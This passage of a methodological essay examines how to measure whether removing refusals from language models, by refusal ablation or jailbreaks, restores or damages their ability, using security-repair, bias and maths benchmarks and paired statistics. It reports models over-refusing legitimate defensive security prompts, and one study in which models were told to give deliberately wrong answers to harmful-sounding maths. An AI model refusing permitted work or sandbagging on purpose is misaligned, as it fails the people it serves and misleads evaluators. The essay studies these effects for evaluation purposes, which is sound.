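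Rewording the prompt achieves much of what ablation does without changing the model. The original model averaged 10.5 usable patches per 59 tasks with security-related wording and produced 32 with neutral wording, about three quarters of the way to the ablated model's 40. At the final stage, the original model produced 2 validated patches from 59 tasks with neutral wording, and the ablated model averaged 2.5 per 59 with the other wordings. The ablated model still produced more patches that compiled, 19 or 20 per 59 tasks with every wording, compared with at most 11 for the original.

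Any restored ability might show in that remaining difference. Under neutral wording, 11 of the original model's 32 usable patches compiled (34%), compared with 19 of the ablated model's 40 (48%). With so few patches, a gap of this size could easily be chance.

The results from the neutral prompts for Python, C and C++ give little support to the idea that ablating refusal restores ability. Li and colleagues ran Gemma on two more sets of vulnerabilities, with different test programs and slightly different definitions of success.

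| Neutral wording | Tasks | Usable, original | Usable, ablated | Compiling, original | Compiling, ablated | Final success, original | Final success, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 59 | 32 | 40 | 11 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Python | 71 | 68 | 61 | not applicable | not applicable | 6 | 5 |
| C and C++ | 65 | 62 | 54 | 36 | 29 | 7 | 4 |

The original Gemma produced more successful patches than the ablated version in all three, by one, one and three patches. The totals were 15 and 10 successes in 195 tasks, a difference well within chance, so these figures don't show that ablation damaged or improved Gemma's repair skill. In C and C++, the original's usable patches also compiled slightly more often, at 58% against 54%.

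### Refusals or malformed patches

Li and colleagues don't report how many of the original model's 124 unusable answers were explicit refusals. Their coverage figure combines refusals with answers that the program couldn't parse, so it is only indirect evidence of how many refusals there were.

One estimate of the original model's refusals starts from the ablated model, which failed to give a usable patch for 57 of the 177 Java tasks. If the ablated model never refused, all 57 failures were malformed patches. If the original produced malformed patches equally often, they made up about 57 of its 124 failures, and the other 67 or so were refusals. Both assumptions are shaky. In Python, C and C++, the ablated model gave 21 unusable answers and the original gave 6, and more refusals are unlikely to explain the increase. Ablation may have made the model worse at keeping to the required format,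 in which case the original would have produced fewer than 57 malformed patches in Java and refused more often than estimated.

Comparing the wordings gives another estimate. If the original model had produced 32 usable patches under every wording, as it did under the neutral one, the total would have been 96 instead of 53. Refusals are the obvious explanation for the 43 missing patches, but some of those responses may have given general advice about the vulnerability without a patch. The difference matters for studying refusal ablation, though both kinds of response are equally useless to a defender.

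The 27 unusable answers under neutral wording are harder to explain as refusals. With neutral prompts, the same model failed on only 3 of 71 Python tasks and 3 of 65 C and C++ tasks. If it tended to refuse neutral repair requests, I would expect it to do so in every language, so a problem with producing or extracting Java patches seems more likely.

### Finding vulnerable lines

Nearly every response on the three shallower tasks was usable, so refusals could have lowered the scores only slightly. The table averages scores over the three wordings. Finding lines is scored with F1, which rewards a model both for naming the vulnerable lines and for not naming others.

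| | Gemma, original | Gemma, ablated | Qwen, original | Qwen, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, usable answers | 97.5% | 97.4% | 96.6% | 91.7% |
| Detection, total score | 58.4% | 57.2% | 55.7% | 56.8% |
| Weakness type, usable answers | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 92.7% |
| Weakness type, total score | 19.3% | 18.5% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Vulnerable lines, usable answers | 97.0% | 97.0% | 99.3% | 98.2% |
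| Vulnerable lines, total score | 4.4% | 5.0% | 2.1% | 3.1% |

On the line-finding task, the original Qwen gave no usable answer to only 0.7% of prompts, so ending refusals could add at most 0.7 points to its score. The score rose by 1.0 points, so something else must have contributed, even if only chance. The ablated Qwen also gave fewer usable answers than the original on all three tasks, whereas fewer refusals would produce more.

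A larger line-finding test used 700 prompts per wording. The next table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts for which the first line the model named was vulnerable.

| Wording | Gemma, original | Gemma, ablated | Qwen, original | Qwen, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10.57% | 11.86% | 6.57% | 10.00% |
| Authorised | 8.29% | 9.43% | 3.43% | 6.57% |
| Security terms | 8.14% | 9.00% | 2.29% | 4.29% |
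| All | 9.00% | 10.10% | 4.10% | 6.95% |

Both ablated models lead in every row. Gemma's lead is 23 prompts out of 2,100 and could be chance. Qwen's lead is 60 prompts, which is much less likely to be chance, and in percentage points it is largest under neutral wording. But in the Java repairs, the lead in usable patches came mostly from prompts with security-related wording. Qwen's line-finding result is therefore the study's best evidence that ablation, or something else about the ablated release, changed the answers themselves.

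It is less clear whether the answers became better. The first line the ablated Qwen named was still wrong 93% of the time. At such low accuracy, a small shift in which lines a model tends to name can move the score by a few points, even if the model understands the code no better. Gemma's results on root causes are also a reason for caution. Over 180 prompts, the original named a correct line first 53 times and the ablated model 51 times, but the ablated model had the slightly higher F1 score, 10.1% against 9.3%.

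A model may also become more willing to call code vulnerable. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models identical code with different surrounding text, such as a reassuring or an alarming description of the task. The task description had the largest effect, with an average susceptibility of 33.2%. Alarming text generally made models flag more of the vulnerable code, but also more of the safe code, by nearly the same amount. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the real flaw.

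Ablation could have a similar effect on line-finding. Reporting how often each model flags safe code and how many lines it names would test this explanation. The detection scores can't test it because they give only the overall share of correct verdicts.

### Sensitivity to wording without refusals

Wording also affects the ablated models, so not every drop in accuracy under security wording comes from refusals. The ablated Qwen's top-1 accuracy fell from 10.00% with neutral prompts to 4.29% with security terms, while the original Qwen's fell from 6.57% to 2.29%.

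Li and colleagues looked at this more closely in Gemma by varying the mention of authorisation separately from the density of security terms. They tested four densities, each with and without authorisation, on 300 line-finding prompts and 397 prompts about the type of weakness. Without authorisation, adding security terms changed the original model's choice of weakness type on 28% to 33% of the prompts, depending on the density, and the ablated model's choice on about 29% at every density. Both models ran with deterministic settings, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes. Ablation seems to have removed little of this sensitivity to security terms.

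Wording still affected which model did better. The original was better at naming the weakness type with neutral prompts, but the comparison shifted towards the ablated model as security terms were added. In the overview, for instance, Gemma's original scored 23.0% to the ablated model's 18.0% with neutral wording, and 17.5% to 18.75% with security terms. Both models nearly always gave a usable answer, so the original must have been answering worse, not less often. An improvement after ablation on these prompts could reasonably count as recovered performance, but the wording caused the loss, and the original scored higher with neutral wording than either model did with security terms.

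### Compressed copies and a missing control

The models in each pair may differ in more than whether they refuse. Li and colleagues present the study as varying only whether refusal is intact, but they also acknowledge, more accurately, that comparing released models doesn't isolate that cause perfectly. All four models were 4-bit copies, in which each weight is rounded to one of a few values to save memory. The two copies in a pair use the same format, but their weights differ, so their rounding errors differ too.

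Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that 4-bit quantization can shift refusals in either direction. On harmless requests that resemble attempts to trick a model, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 5.7 points more often than the uncompressed model, and a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B refused 8.6 points less often. The effect also depends on the quantization format. The format Li and colleagues used for Gemma produced no significant shift in either of the two small models Kaya tested with it, while the format they used for Qwen produced one in one of three models.

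Rounding is unlikely to explain the main Java result. The original model's usable patches fell from 32 to 8 when the prompt's wording changed. Both counts came from the same compressed copy, so the rounding errors were the same. Those errors might make the model more sensitive to security terms, but a neutral prompt would still recover most of the patches.

This objection is stronger for smaller differences. *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) found that 4-bit compression largely preserves the correctness of generated code, although results vary somewhat with the technique. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, d'Aloisio and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 compression settings on six models that repaired Java bugs. Compressed and uncompressed models could repair a similar number of bugs but different ones, sometimes with little overlap. A few such changes could decide a final comparison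 of 2 patches against 6.

The study also has no random-direction control. In the May experiment, such a control reduced refusals of security tasks as much as refusal ablation did. Kaya's work shows how to build a stronger control. Kaya made six copies of Llama-3.2-3B with random errors of the same size as the real rounding error. Compliance with a set of harmful requests changed by between -7.3 and +6.5 points in these copies, with an average close to zero, while real 4-bit rounding lowered it by 10.3 points.

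The equivalent control for Gemma and Qwen would be to ablate several random directions, compressing each resulting model in the same way as the released one. If these ablations also raised Qwen's line-finding accuracy, its gain would not be specific to ablating refusal. If the randomly ablated models lost as many Java patches under security wording as the original model does, there would be a much stronger case that refusal ablation itself restores coverage.

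### The case for end-to-end usefulness

A refusal is no use to a defender, whatever the model knows. On this view, the main figure should be the number of tasks that end in a working result, with refusals counted as failures. Dividing by the number of usable answers would hide the refusals.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a real case. The company, which hosts open AI models and datasets, had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events after an intrusion in July 2026. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing the attacker's commands. It then ran the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes its chief executive, Clem Delangue: "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads".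 Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in the argument, but the practical problem is plain enough. (Hugging Face says explicitly that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.)

The blocks came from the providers' safeguards, which Li and colleagues leave out of their study. But models' own refusals cause the same kind of loss. In the competition data of Campbell and colleagues, models refused 30.5% of legitimate defensive prompts that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of those without. They refused 50.0% of prompts that contained such a term and also mentioned authorisation. These rates are probably too high, because the automatic detector that produced them flagged half of a sample of 200 responses as refusals, while human annotators flagged 35%. Still, the pattern matches the original Gemma's loss of Java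 patches. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) also gives an example of three leading models refusing one request and complying with another that differs only in its preamble.

Comparing end-to-end usefulness shows which released model will give a defender more working results with the prompts the defender actually writes. This is useful for choosing a tool, but it doesn't show whether ablation improved the model's ability to repair code.

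The answer also depends on the mix of prompts. In the Java total, which weights each wording equally, the ablated Gemma produced 6 validated patches and the original 2. Taking these small counts at face value, the original would produce more if over about 71% of the prompts used neutral wording. A team that can standardise its prompts might therefore choose differently from one whose staff improvise them during an attack.

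Scoring every failure as zero doesn't account for the harm a bad patch can do. The ablated Gemma produced 114 usable patches that didn't pass full validation, and the original produced 51. Where good tests exist, most of these only waste some computing time. Without good tests, a defender may install a patch that leaves the flaw in place, which can be worse than a refusal because a refusal makes it obvious that the work still has to be done.

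## Why accuracy on the answered questions can mislead

Ablation changes which questions the model answers, so dropping refusals from the denominator to compare skill means scoring the original and ablated models on different sets of questions. In the Java repairs, for example, the totals for each wording show only that somewhere between 13 and 53 of the 177 tasks were answered by both Gemma models.

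### The paired breakdown

The original model in the earlier example answers 80 of 100 coding questions and gets 64 right. Suppose the ablated model answers all 100. It correctly answers 60 of the 80 questions that the original answered, and 18 of the 20 that the original refused.

| | Original model | Ablated model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 64 of 100 (64%) | 78 of 100 (78%) | +14 |
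| Accuracy among answered | 64 of 80 (80%) | 78 of 100 (78%) | −2 |
| Accuracy on the answered-by-both set | 64 of 80 (80%) | 60 of 80 (75%) | −5 |

The ablated model does worse than the original on the 80 questions that both answer, even though its total is much higher and its accuracy on the questions it answers is almost the same. Combining all its answers into one percentage hides most of this loss, because it gets 90% of the newly answered questions right.

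An exact breakdown keeps these effects apart. Each question belongs to one of four groups: both models answer it, only the ablated model does, only the original does, or neither does. If a refusal scores zero, then over N questions

change in total score = (net change in correct answers on the answered-by-both set + newly answered questions now right − newly refused questions formerly right) / N

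Here that is (−4 + 18 − 0) / 100, or 14 points. The formula needs no assumptions about how hard the questions are. Questions that both models refuse don't affect the total because they score zero both times. A new refusal lowers the total only if the original model answered the question correctly.

Changing only the prompt can greatly change accuracy on the answered questions. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave five models short factual questions under four system prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. On average, accuracy on the answered questions was 49% higher in a model's most cautious run than in its least cautious one, while the share of all questions answered correctly was 80% lower. Both differences are percentages of the model's average across the four prompts. The weights stayed the same, but the cautious runs left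 out more of the questions that the models would have got wrong.

If a model refuses questions it is likely to get wrong, ablating refusal would tend to add doubtful answers and lower accuracy on the answered questions. But a model that refuses because a prompt contains the word "exploit" may be refusing easy questions, and ablation could then raise that accuracy. We therefore can't predict from the answer rate whether accuracy on the answered questions will rise or fall.

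### A Korean test of bias

The clearest measurement of this selection problem comes from a test of bias rather than skill, without refusal ablation. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to write Korean in a different style, with shorter replies and fewer lists, then looked for changes in behaviour that the training had not targeted.

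One of the tests was KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark about social stereotypes. Han used 8,139 of its ambiguous questions, in which the context doesn't contain enough information to pick out a person, so the correct response is "unknown". A model that picks someone anyway gives either a stereotyped or a counter-stereotyped answer. Choosing "unknown" corresponds to a refusal, although here it is correct, and the share of the other answers that are stereotyped corresponds to accuracy among answered questions.

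Han compared the base model with the style-trained version and two versions built on it. The safety version had extra training on 2,757 pairs of preferred and rejected replies to scenarios about social groups. The compliance version learned to include standard warnings when discussing investments. The base model answered 18.6% of the ambiguous questions, the style version 19.9%, the compliance version 12.2% and the safety version about 7%.

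Han compared the sets of answered questions using the Jaccard index, the number of questions that both versions answered divided by the number that at least one answered. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no questions.

| Versions compared | Overlap of answered sets |
|---|---|
| Base and style | 0.860 |
| Style and compliance | 0.603 |
| Style and safety | 0.346 |

Two models with similar answer rates may not have answered the same questions. Even in the first pair, where the rates are only 1.3 points apart, an overlap of 0.860 means that both versions answered about 1,450 questions, while the base model alone answered about 65 and the style version alone about 170.

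The stereotyped share of answers rose from 86.2% in the style version to 93.0% in the safety version. Judging by Han's counts for individual questions, the share rose because counter-stereotyped answers disappeared faster than stereotyped ones, not because safety training made the model more inclined to stereotype. The style version gave 1,397 stereotyped answers and 223 counter-stereotyped ones. The safety version still answered 527 of the questions in the first group (38%) but only 37 in the second (17%), and it answered 11 questions on which the style version had chosen "unknown". The total number of stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535.

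On the 564 questions that both versions answered, the style version gave 527 stereotyped answers (93.4%) and the safety version gave 524 (92.9%). The safety version's rate was therefore half a point lower on the same questions, although it was 6.8 points higher when the two versions were compared on different sets of questions.

Han also used a permutation test, which removes any real difference in content between the versions by shuffling the labels that record which version gave which answer. If the versions had answered the same questions, the shuffled gaps would centre on zero. Instead, the gap expected from composition alone was between 4.73 and 7.04 points, a range that contained the observed gap. The p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference, was 0.87. Han treats the test only as a diagnostic because it assumes that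 the questions are independent, but many of them share a template. The counts for individual questions are stronger evidence.

Splitting the change by overall rates doesn't solve the problem either. Han splits the change in stereotyped answers into a part from answering more or less often and a part from the changed share of given answers that are stereotyped. In the coding example, the same split gives +16 points for the higher answer rate (20% × 80%) and −2 for the lower accuracy. These add up to the total change of +14, but the −2 doesn't measure skill on any fixed set of questions. Han also declines to treat the second part as evidence about the model's preferences.

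The exact figures may differ for other models or for coding tests, but the selection problem would still apply because it comes from comparing percentages over different sets of questions. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

Explicit refusals can be just as selective. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B matching prompts about people of different nationalities with various mental health conditions. It refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. An evaluator who discards the refusals is left with 17 replies about North Koreans and 40 about Americans. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the scores for completed replies. An ablation study could do the same for each topic and wording, which would at least show what kinds of question entered the comparison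 after ablation.

### What running both models on every question reveals

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when patients die before the end of a trial. Suppose a trial compares quality of life after a year, and the treatment keeps some frail patients alive. The surviving treated patients then include more frail people, so their average may be lower even if the treatment harmed nobody. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* uses longer survival among frail patients as an example of when comparing survivors is biased. The frail patients are like the hard questions that only the ablated model answers.

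Principal stratification is a way of handling outcomes that exist or can be seen for only some subjects. It groups subjects by what would happen to them under both treatments. As Ding and Lu (2016), in *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores*, explain, a patient's group doesn't depend on which treatment the patient actually receives, so comparing treatments within a group gives a genuine causal effect. When the missing outcomes are due to death, the only effect that makes sense is the one for patients who would survive either way. The corresponding groups of questions are these:

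| Patient would survive | Corresponding questions | Accuracy that researchers can observe |
|---|---|---|
| With or without treatment | Answered by both models | Both models |
| Only with treatment | Newly answered after ablation | Ablated model only |
| Only without treatment | Newly refused after ablation | Original model only |
| In neither case | Refused by both models | Neither model |

In a trial, researchers usually can't tell which group a patient belongs to, because each patient gets only one of the treatments. In *The Potential for Bias in Principal Causal Effect Estimation*, Zigler and Belin (2011) analysed a trial of two treatments for broken jaws in which surgeons could overrule the random assignment. Of the 142 patients, 53 were assigned the older treatment and got it. Some would have received whichever treatment they were assigned, while others would have received the older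 one regardless. The data didn't directly show which patients were which, so Zigler and Belin had to use a model to estimate this.

Experimenters with two models can avoid this step by giving every question to both and seeing which group it falls into, apart from variation between runs. They can also check monotonicity, an assumption that researchers running trials often have to make without testing it. Here it would mean that ablation never causes a new refusal, which they can test by counting the questions that only the ablated model refuses.

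Comparing the models on the questions both answered shows how ablation affected those answers, but not how the original model would have done on the questions it refused. In the example, the original might have been able to solve any number k of the 20 refused questions. Its underlying ability would then be 64 + k out of 100, compared with 78 for the ablated model. The change in ability is therefore 14 − k points, which ranges from a gain of 14 (k = 0) to a loss of 6 (k = 20).

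If the original model could have solved 16 of the 20, the same 80% accuracy it had elsewhere, ablation lowered its overall accuracy by 2 points. If it could have solved 18, the newly answered questions show no change in ability, and the only effect is the 4 lost answers. We can't tell from the results which case is true. Ding and Lu note that such bounds are often too wide to be informative in trials as well.

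Unlike a dead patient, who has no quality of life to measure, a model that refuses a question may still be able to solve it, so a known-ability baseline can supply the missing figure. As a simple substitute, Pan and colleagues asked the refused questions again with a prompt that required an answer. This suits refusals that come from uncertainty, but a model that mistakes a question for a harmful request may refuse again. If it answers, the new prompt may have affected the quality of the answer.

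The set of questions both models answered may also be unrepresentative. If the original model refused mostly security questions, the remaining questions are mostly about other subjects, and a 5-point loss in accuracy on them doesn't show how much accuracy was lost on security questions.

### Refusals that change from run to run

A question's group, which we have treated as fixed so far, can change between runs. Many evaluators sample the model's words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a question in one run and answer it in the next. In *Behavioral Coherence (2025)*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered a questionnaire in the role of 627 people, three times each. It refused at least once for 107 of them but in all three runs for only 17. For the other 90, a single run could have shown either a refusal or an answer.

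This randomness can make identical models appear different. Suppose two identical models each answer each of 20 borderline questions half the time. In a typical run, both answer 5, both refuse 5, and each answers 5 that the other refuses. An experimenter would record 5 newly answered and 5 newly refused questions even though nothing had changed.

Experimenters can measure how often each model answers a question by sampling it repeatedly, as Pan and colleagues did with 100 samples per question. Experimenters can then compare accuracy on the questions that both models nearly always answer, using a cut-off chosen in advance. Or they can keep all the questions and weight each by the probability that both models answer it, which is the product of the two answering probabilities if the runs are independent. The borderline questions then get a weight of a quarter, so they affect the result without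 dominating it.

Comparing two runs of the original model also helps. If the sets of questions answered in each have an overlap of 0.90, an overlap of 0.88 between the original and ablated models is weak evidence that ablation changed which questions the model answers.

Making the model always choose its most probable next word removes deliberate randomness but not all variation. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1 8B this way on 25,282 benchmark questions twice, using the same command. Between the two runs, 1.3% of the questions switched between being scored right and wrong. When they changed the hardware or software running the model, 2.4% to 2.8% switched. They attribute these changes to small rounding errors that depend on how the computer orders its calculations.

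Whether a model answers can also depend on the order of the options. Han presented 1,402 KoBBQ questions to the safety version with the options in three orders, and on 7.8% of them it switched between answering and choosing "unknown". The original and ablated models should therefore get the options in the same order. Repeating a test with several orders would show which questions are borderline.

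### Telling a paired difference from chance

McNemar's test (1947) checks whether two sets of results on the same questions differ by more than chance. It counts only the questions that exactly one model gets right, because questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't favour either model.

Of the questions both models answered in the example, the original got 64 right and the ablated model got 60. That is a net loss of 4, but more than 4 answers may have changed between right and wrong. Suppose the ablated model lost 9 correct answers and gained 5. If ablation had no effect on accuracy, each of the 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 would occur about 42% of the time (exact p = 0.42). The loss could therefore easily be due to chance.

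A net loss of 4 cannot be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because even the most lopsided split, 4 losses and no gains, gives a p-value of 0.125. If answers changed at the same rate, a test would need about 550 questions in the answered-by-both set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 5 points.

The same test gives a very different result on the total score. The 18 newly answered questions that the ablated model gets right, added to the 5 gains, make 23 gains against 9 losses, with a p-value of 0.02. This is decent evidence that the ablated model gives more correct answers on question sets like this one. But most of the gains come from questions the original model refused, so the test on the questions both models answered is the relevant one for measuring skill.

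Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of McNemar's test because they want to know only whether a compressed or otherwise optimised model has become worse. Ablation could plausibly make answers better or worse, so the two-sided version used here is safer. They also explain that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty, by a factor of about 2.2 in the typical case they describe. In the example, treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions gives the difference a standard error of 6.6 points, while the paired calculation gives 4.6. Their paired test detected a drop of only 0.79 points over the 25,282 questions, with a p-value of about 0.00002.

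The paired bootstrap estimates a range for the difference in accuracy. It resamples the 80 questions thousands of times, keeping the two models' results on each question together, and records the difference each time. With 9 losses and 5 gains, the observed difference is −5 points, and the middle 95% of the resampled differences runs from roughly −14 to +4. The result is therefore compatible with either serious damage or a small improvement. For the total score over all 100 questions, the corresponding range is about +3 to +25. Both ranges are probably slightly too narrow because there are so few questions.

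The paired bootstrap and McNemar's test work on refusals as well as on correct answers. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) compared refusals of 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. Gemma-2-9B refused all 100 in English and 60 in Somali, so in all 40 pairs that differed, it refused only the English version. The paired bootstrap gave an interval of 31 to 50 points for the 40-point gap, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of about two in a trillion. Before attributing a higher score to fewer refusals, researchers running an ablation study could use the same calculations to establish whether refusals really fell.

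In their simple form, both methods assume that the questions are independent. Han's 8,139 KoBBQ questions come from 264 templates, and questions from one template share their wording. Using McNemar's test on individual questions, Han found that each of three separately trained style versions differed from the base model in answer rate. When Han resampled whole templates instead, the ranges for two of the three differences included zero. One of those two versions answered 0.46 points more often than the base model, with a range from −0.51 to +1.44. A bootstrap for the Java repairs should likewise resample whole vulnerabilities, keeping all three wordings and both models' results together.

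## Mathematics the model is known to be able to do

Running both models on every question doesn't show how many of the refused questions the original model could have solved. Experimenters can find that number by starting with questions the model demonstrably solves, making it refuse them, then removing the refusal and comparing its accuracy with its original accuracy.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models mainly on school mathematics. They lifted the refusals with eight jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Most work through the prompt, and none is a refusal ablation. Some left the model's accuracy almost intact, while the worst reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered by 91%. Jailbreaks with similar answer rates could differ greatly in how much they reduced accuracy, so getting a model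 to answer again doesn't guarantee that it will solve the problems.

### Making a model refuse arithmetic

The main test used 1,000 word problems from GSM8K, which chat models have no reason to refuse. Nikolić and colleagues created refusals in Meta's Llama 3.1 models in two ways. One was a system prompt instruction not to answer mathematics questions. The other, used only on the two smaller models, was fine-tuning on about 8,800 examples that taught the model to refuse such questions in varied words.

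| Model | Baseline accuracy on GSM8K | Refusals when instructed | Refusals after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.1% | 69.5% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.9% | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 78.3% | not tested |

The baseline is the accuracy of the unmodified model. The 70B model is the clearest case because it solves nearly all the questions and refuses nearly all of them when instructed to. The instruction worked less well on the 8B model, which still answered about 30% of the questions. A method that had no effect on that model would therefore show an answer rate of about 30%.

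### Answering again and solving again

Nikolić and colleagues report the answer rate and the accuracy among answered questions separately. If B is the baseline accuracy and A is the accuracy among answered questions after the refusal has been lifted, then

share of baseline accuracy lost = (B − A) / B

The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost among answered questions. For the 70B model, a 10% loss lowers accuracy from 93.9% to 84.5%, and a 91% loss lowers it to about 8.5%.

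The 91% loss occurred on GSM8K with the instructed 70B model (the paper's abstract gives the maximum as 92%). Answer rates also varied a lot, and most methods got this model to answer fewer than half of the GSM8K questions. But there was no clear relation between how often a method got an answer and how much it reduced accuracy. In the fine-tuned 70B model, too, the relation was weak at best.

Losses weren't consistently larger on harder problems either. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five difficulty levels, the 70B model's baseline accuracy was 90.1% at level 1 and 44.5% at level 5. The method that removed 91% of accuracy on GSM8K removed somewhat over 80% at level 5.

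Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger Llama models lost about as much as smaller ones. Newer models haven't followed that pattern. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five sets of harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its baseline accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. The two studies used different models, methods and questions. Zhu and colleagues induced no refusals and divided correct answers by all questions, so their figures don't show how many answers were wrong and how many were missing. Still, the large losses reported in 2025 are a poor guide to what a strong current model would lose.

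We can't predict from either set of figures how much an ablation will reduce performance. An ablation changes the model and leaves the prompt intact, so it doesn't garble the wording of the question, which a prompt-based jailbreak can make harder to follow.

### Whether the induced refusal had lowered ability

The comparison with the baseline would be unfair if teaching the model to refuse mathematics had also made it worse at mathematics. Nikolić and colleagues checked this by directly reversing the instruction or fine-tuning that had created the refusal. Reversing the instruction restored answers with no loss of accuracy, and reversing the fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy.

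The check is most convincing for the instruction, which doesn't change the weights and so cannot have erased any skill. Reversing the fine-tuning is weaker evidence because it involves more training on the same topic, which might have repaired the model's arithmetic if the refusal training had damaged it.

They also gave the 8B model tests on subjects it had not learned to refuse.

| Test | Topic the model refuses | Unmodified | Instructed to refuse | Fine-tuned to refuse |
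|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, social sciences and humanities | Mathematics | 83.6% | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| MATH, level 1 | Biology | 88.5% | 91.2% | 87.0% |

The MMLU test has 1,425 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1 point, and the differences in that row could easily be due to chance. The largest difference on MATH is a rise of 2.8 points under an instruction to refuse biology, which doesn't suggest damage.

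These results make general damage unlikely in the 8B model, but they provide little evidence about performance in the refused subject, because the model trained to refuse mathematics was tested on humanities. They also don't cover the 70B model, which produced the main result.

### The same sums about bombs and unicorns

A refusal created for an experiment may behave differently from one that a developer's safety training produced. To test existing refusals, Nikolić and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite GSM8K problems in alarming terms, such as changing "1 + 1" to "1 bomb + 1 bomb", while keeping the numbers and the logic. If the model under test still answered, GPT-4o tried another alarming topic, up to five times. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the resulting set, which they call EvilMath.

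A model might do badly on EvilMath questions just because they are strange, or because the rewriting spoiled the problem. The researchers therefore had each question rewritten again with odd but harmless things, such as unicorns and magical potions, and called this set UnicornMath. They kept an EvilMath question only if the model solved its UnicornMath version. If the first rewriting had lost a necessary number, the UnicornMath version would probably lack it too, and the researchers would drop the question.

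In one example, the UnicornMath version is about a worker who is paid in cargo and gets several raises. The model correctly calculated a difference of 20 kilograms. It refused the EvilMath version, which is about smuggling. After a jailbreak, it answered with several lines of working, but it applied the raises to the wrong shipments and got 7 kilograms. Counting only refusals would score the jailbreak as a complete success.

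Over the whole set, Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its baseline accuracy, although some methods got it to answer more than 99% of the questions. This is the design's best evidence on refusals from ordinary safety training, but the reported baseline of 56.5% is puzzling. If the researchers kept only questions whose UnicornMath version the model had solved, its accuracy on those versions should be close to 100%. Perhaps the 56.5% describes UnicornMath before filtering. A 26% loss would leave accuracy at about 42% if the baseline is 56.5%, and at about 74% if it is 100%.

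Llama 3.1 405B's low score on UnicornMath also shows why the control was needed. The model solved 95.1% of the GSM8K questions but only 52.0% of UnicornMath, which is supposed to contain the same kind of sums. Either the strange wording makes the problems much harder or the rewriting broke many of them. *SafeMath* (2026) suggests that broken problems are at least part of the explanation. It describes a similar set of harmful-sounding problems, rewritten from about 4,000 short GSM8K questions. A judge model could solve only about 1,920 of the rewritten problems, and people then checked that these were well posed.

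Keeping only the questions a model answered correctly in a single run can make its accuracy appear to drop on the next run, even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 questions, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the remaining 30. The filter keeps about 60 questions, the 50 reliable ones and about 10 that the model happened to solve. On a second run it would solve about 55 of those 60, so its accuracy would drop from 100% to about 92%. Running UnicornMath twice, once to choose the questions and once to measure the baseline, would remove this effect.

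A wrong answer to a problem the model is known to be able to solve does not necessarily mean it has lost ability. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) used UnicornMath to find which problems each model could solve, then gave it the EvilMath versions and told it to make deliberate mistakes when answering harmful questions. The models got some of these problems wrong. The researchers then shifted the activations of QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, along a direction associated with dishonesty. The share of newly wrong answers fell to 5% or rose to 96%, depending on which way they shifted the activations.

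An activation change can therefore greatly raise accuracy on questions that the model already knew how to answer. If safety training had taught a model to give weak answers to alarming questions, refusal ablation might likewise improve those answers without increasing the underlying skill. Here, though, the researchers had told the model to deceive, so the result shows only that such a gain is possible.

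### Which questions the percentages cover

In the formula for the loss, B covers all the questions and A covers only those the model answered after the refusal was lifted. This is the selection problem again, but here we can calculate its effect. The 70B model got about 61 of the 1,000 GSM8K questions wrong at baseline. Suppose a method gets it to answer 500. If those 500 include all 61, the model's baseline accuracy on them was 87.8%, and selection alone would produce an apparent loss of 6.5%. If they include none of the 61, its baseline accuracy on them was 100%, and selection would hide a loss of about the same size. These effects are far too small to explain a loss of 91%.

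The smaller losses are less secure, especially where the model answered few questions. In a second test, one of the methods that largely preserved accuracy got the instructed 70B model to answer fewer than 20% of the 1,000 biosecurity questions. The model's baseline accuracy there was 79.2%, so it got about 208 wrong. The questions it answered after ablation could in principle all have been ones it used to get wrong, or all ones it used to get right. Recomputing B on only the answered questions would settle this, and the experimenters already have the data.

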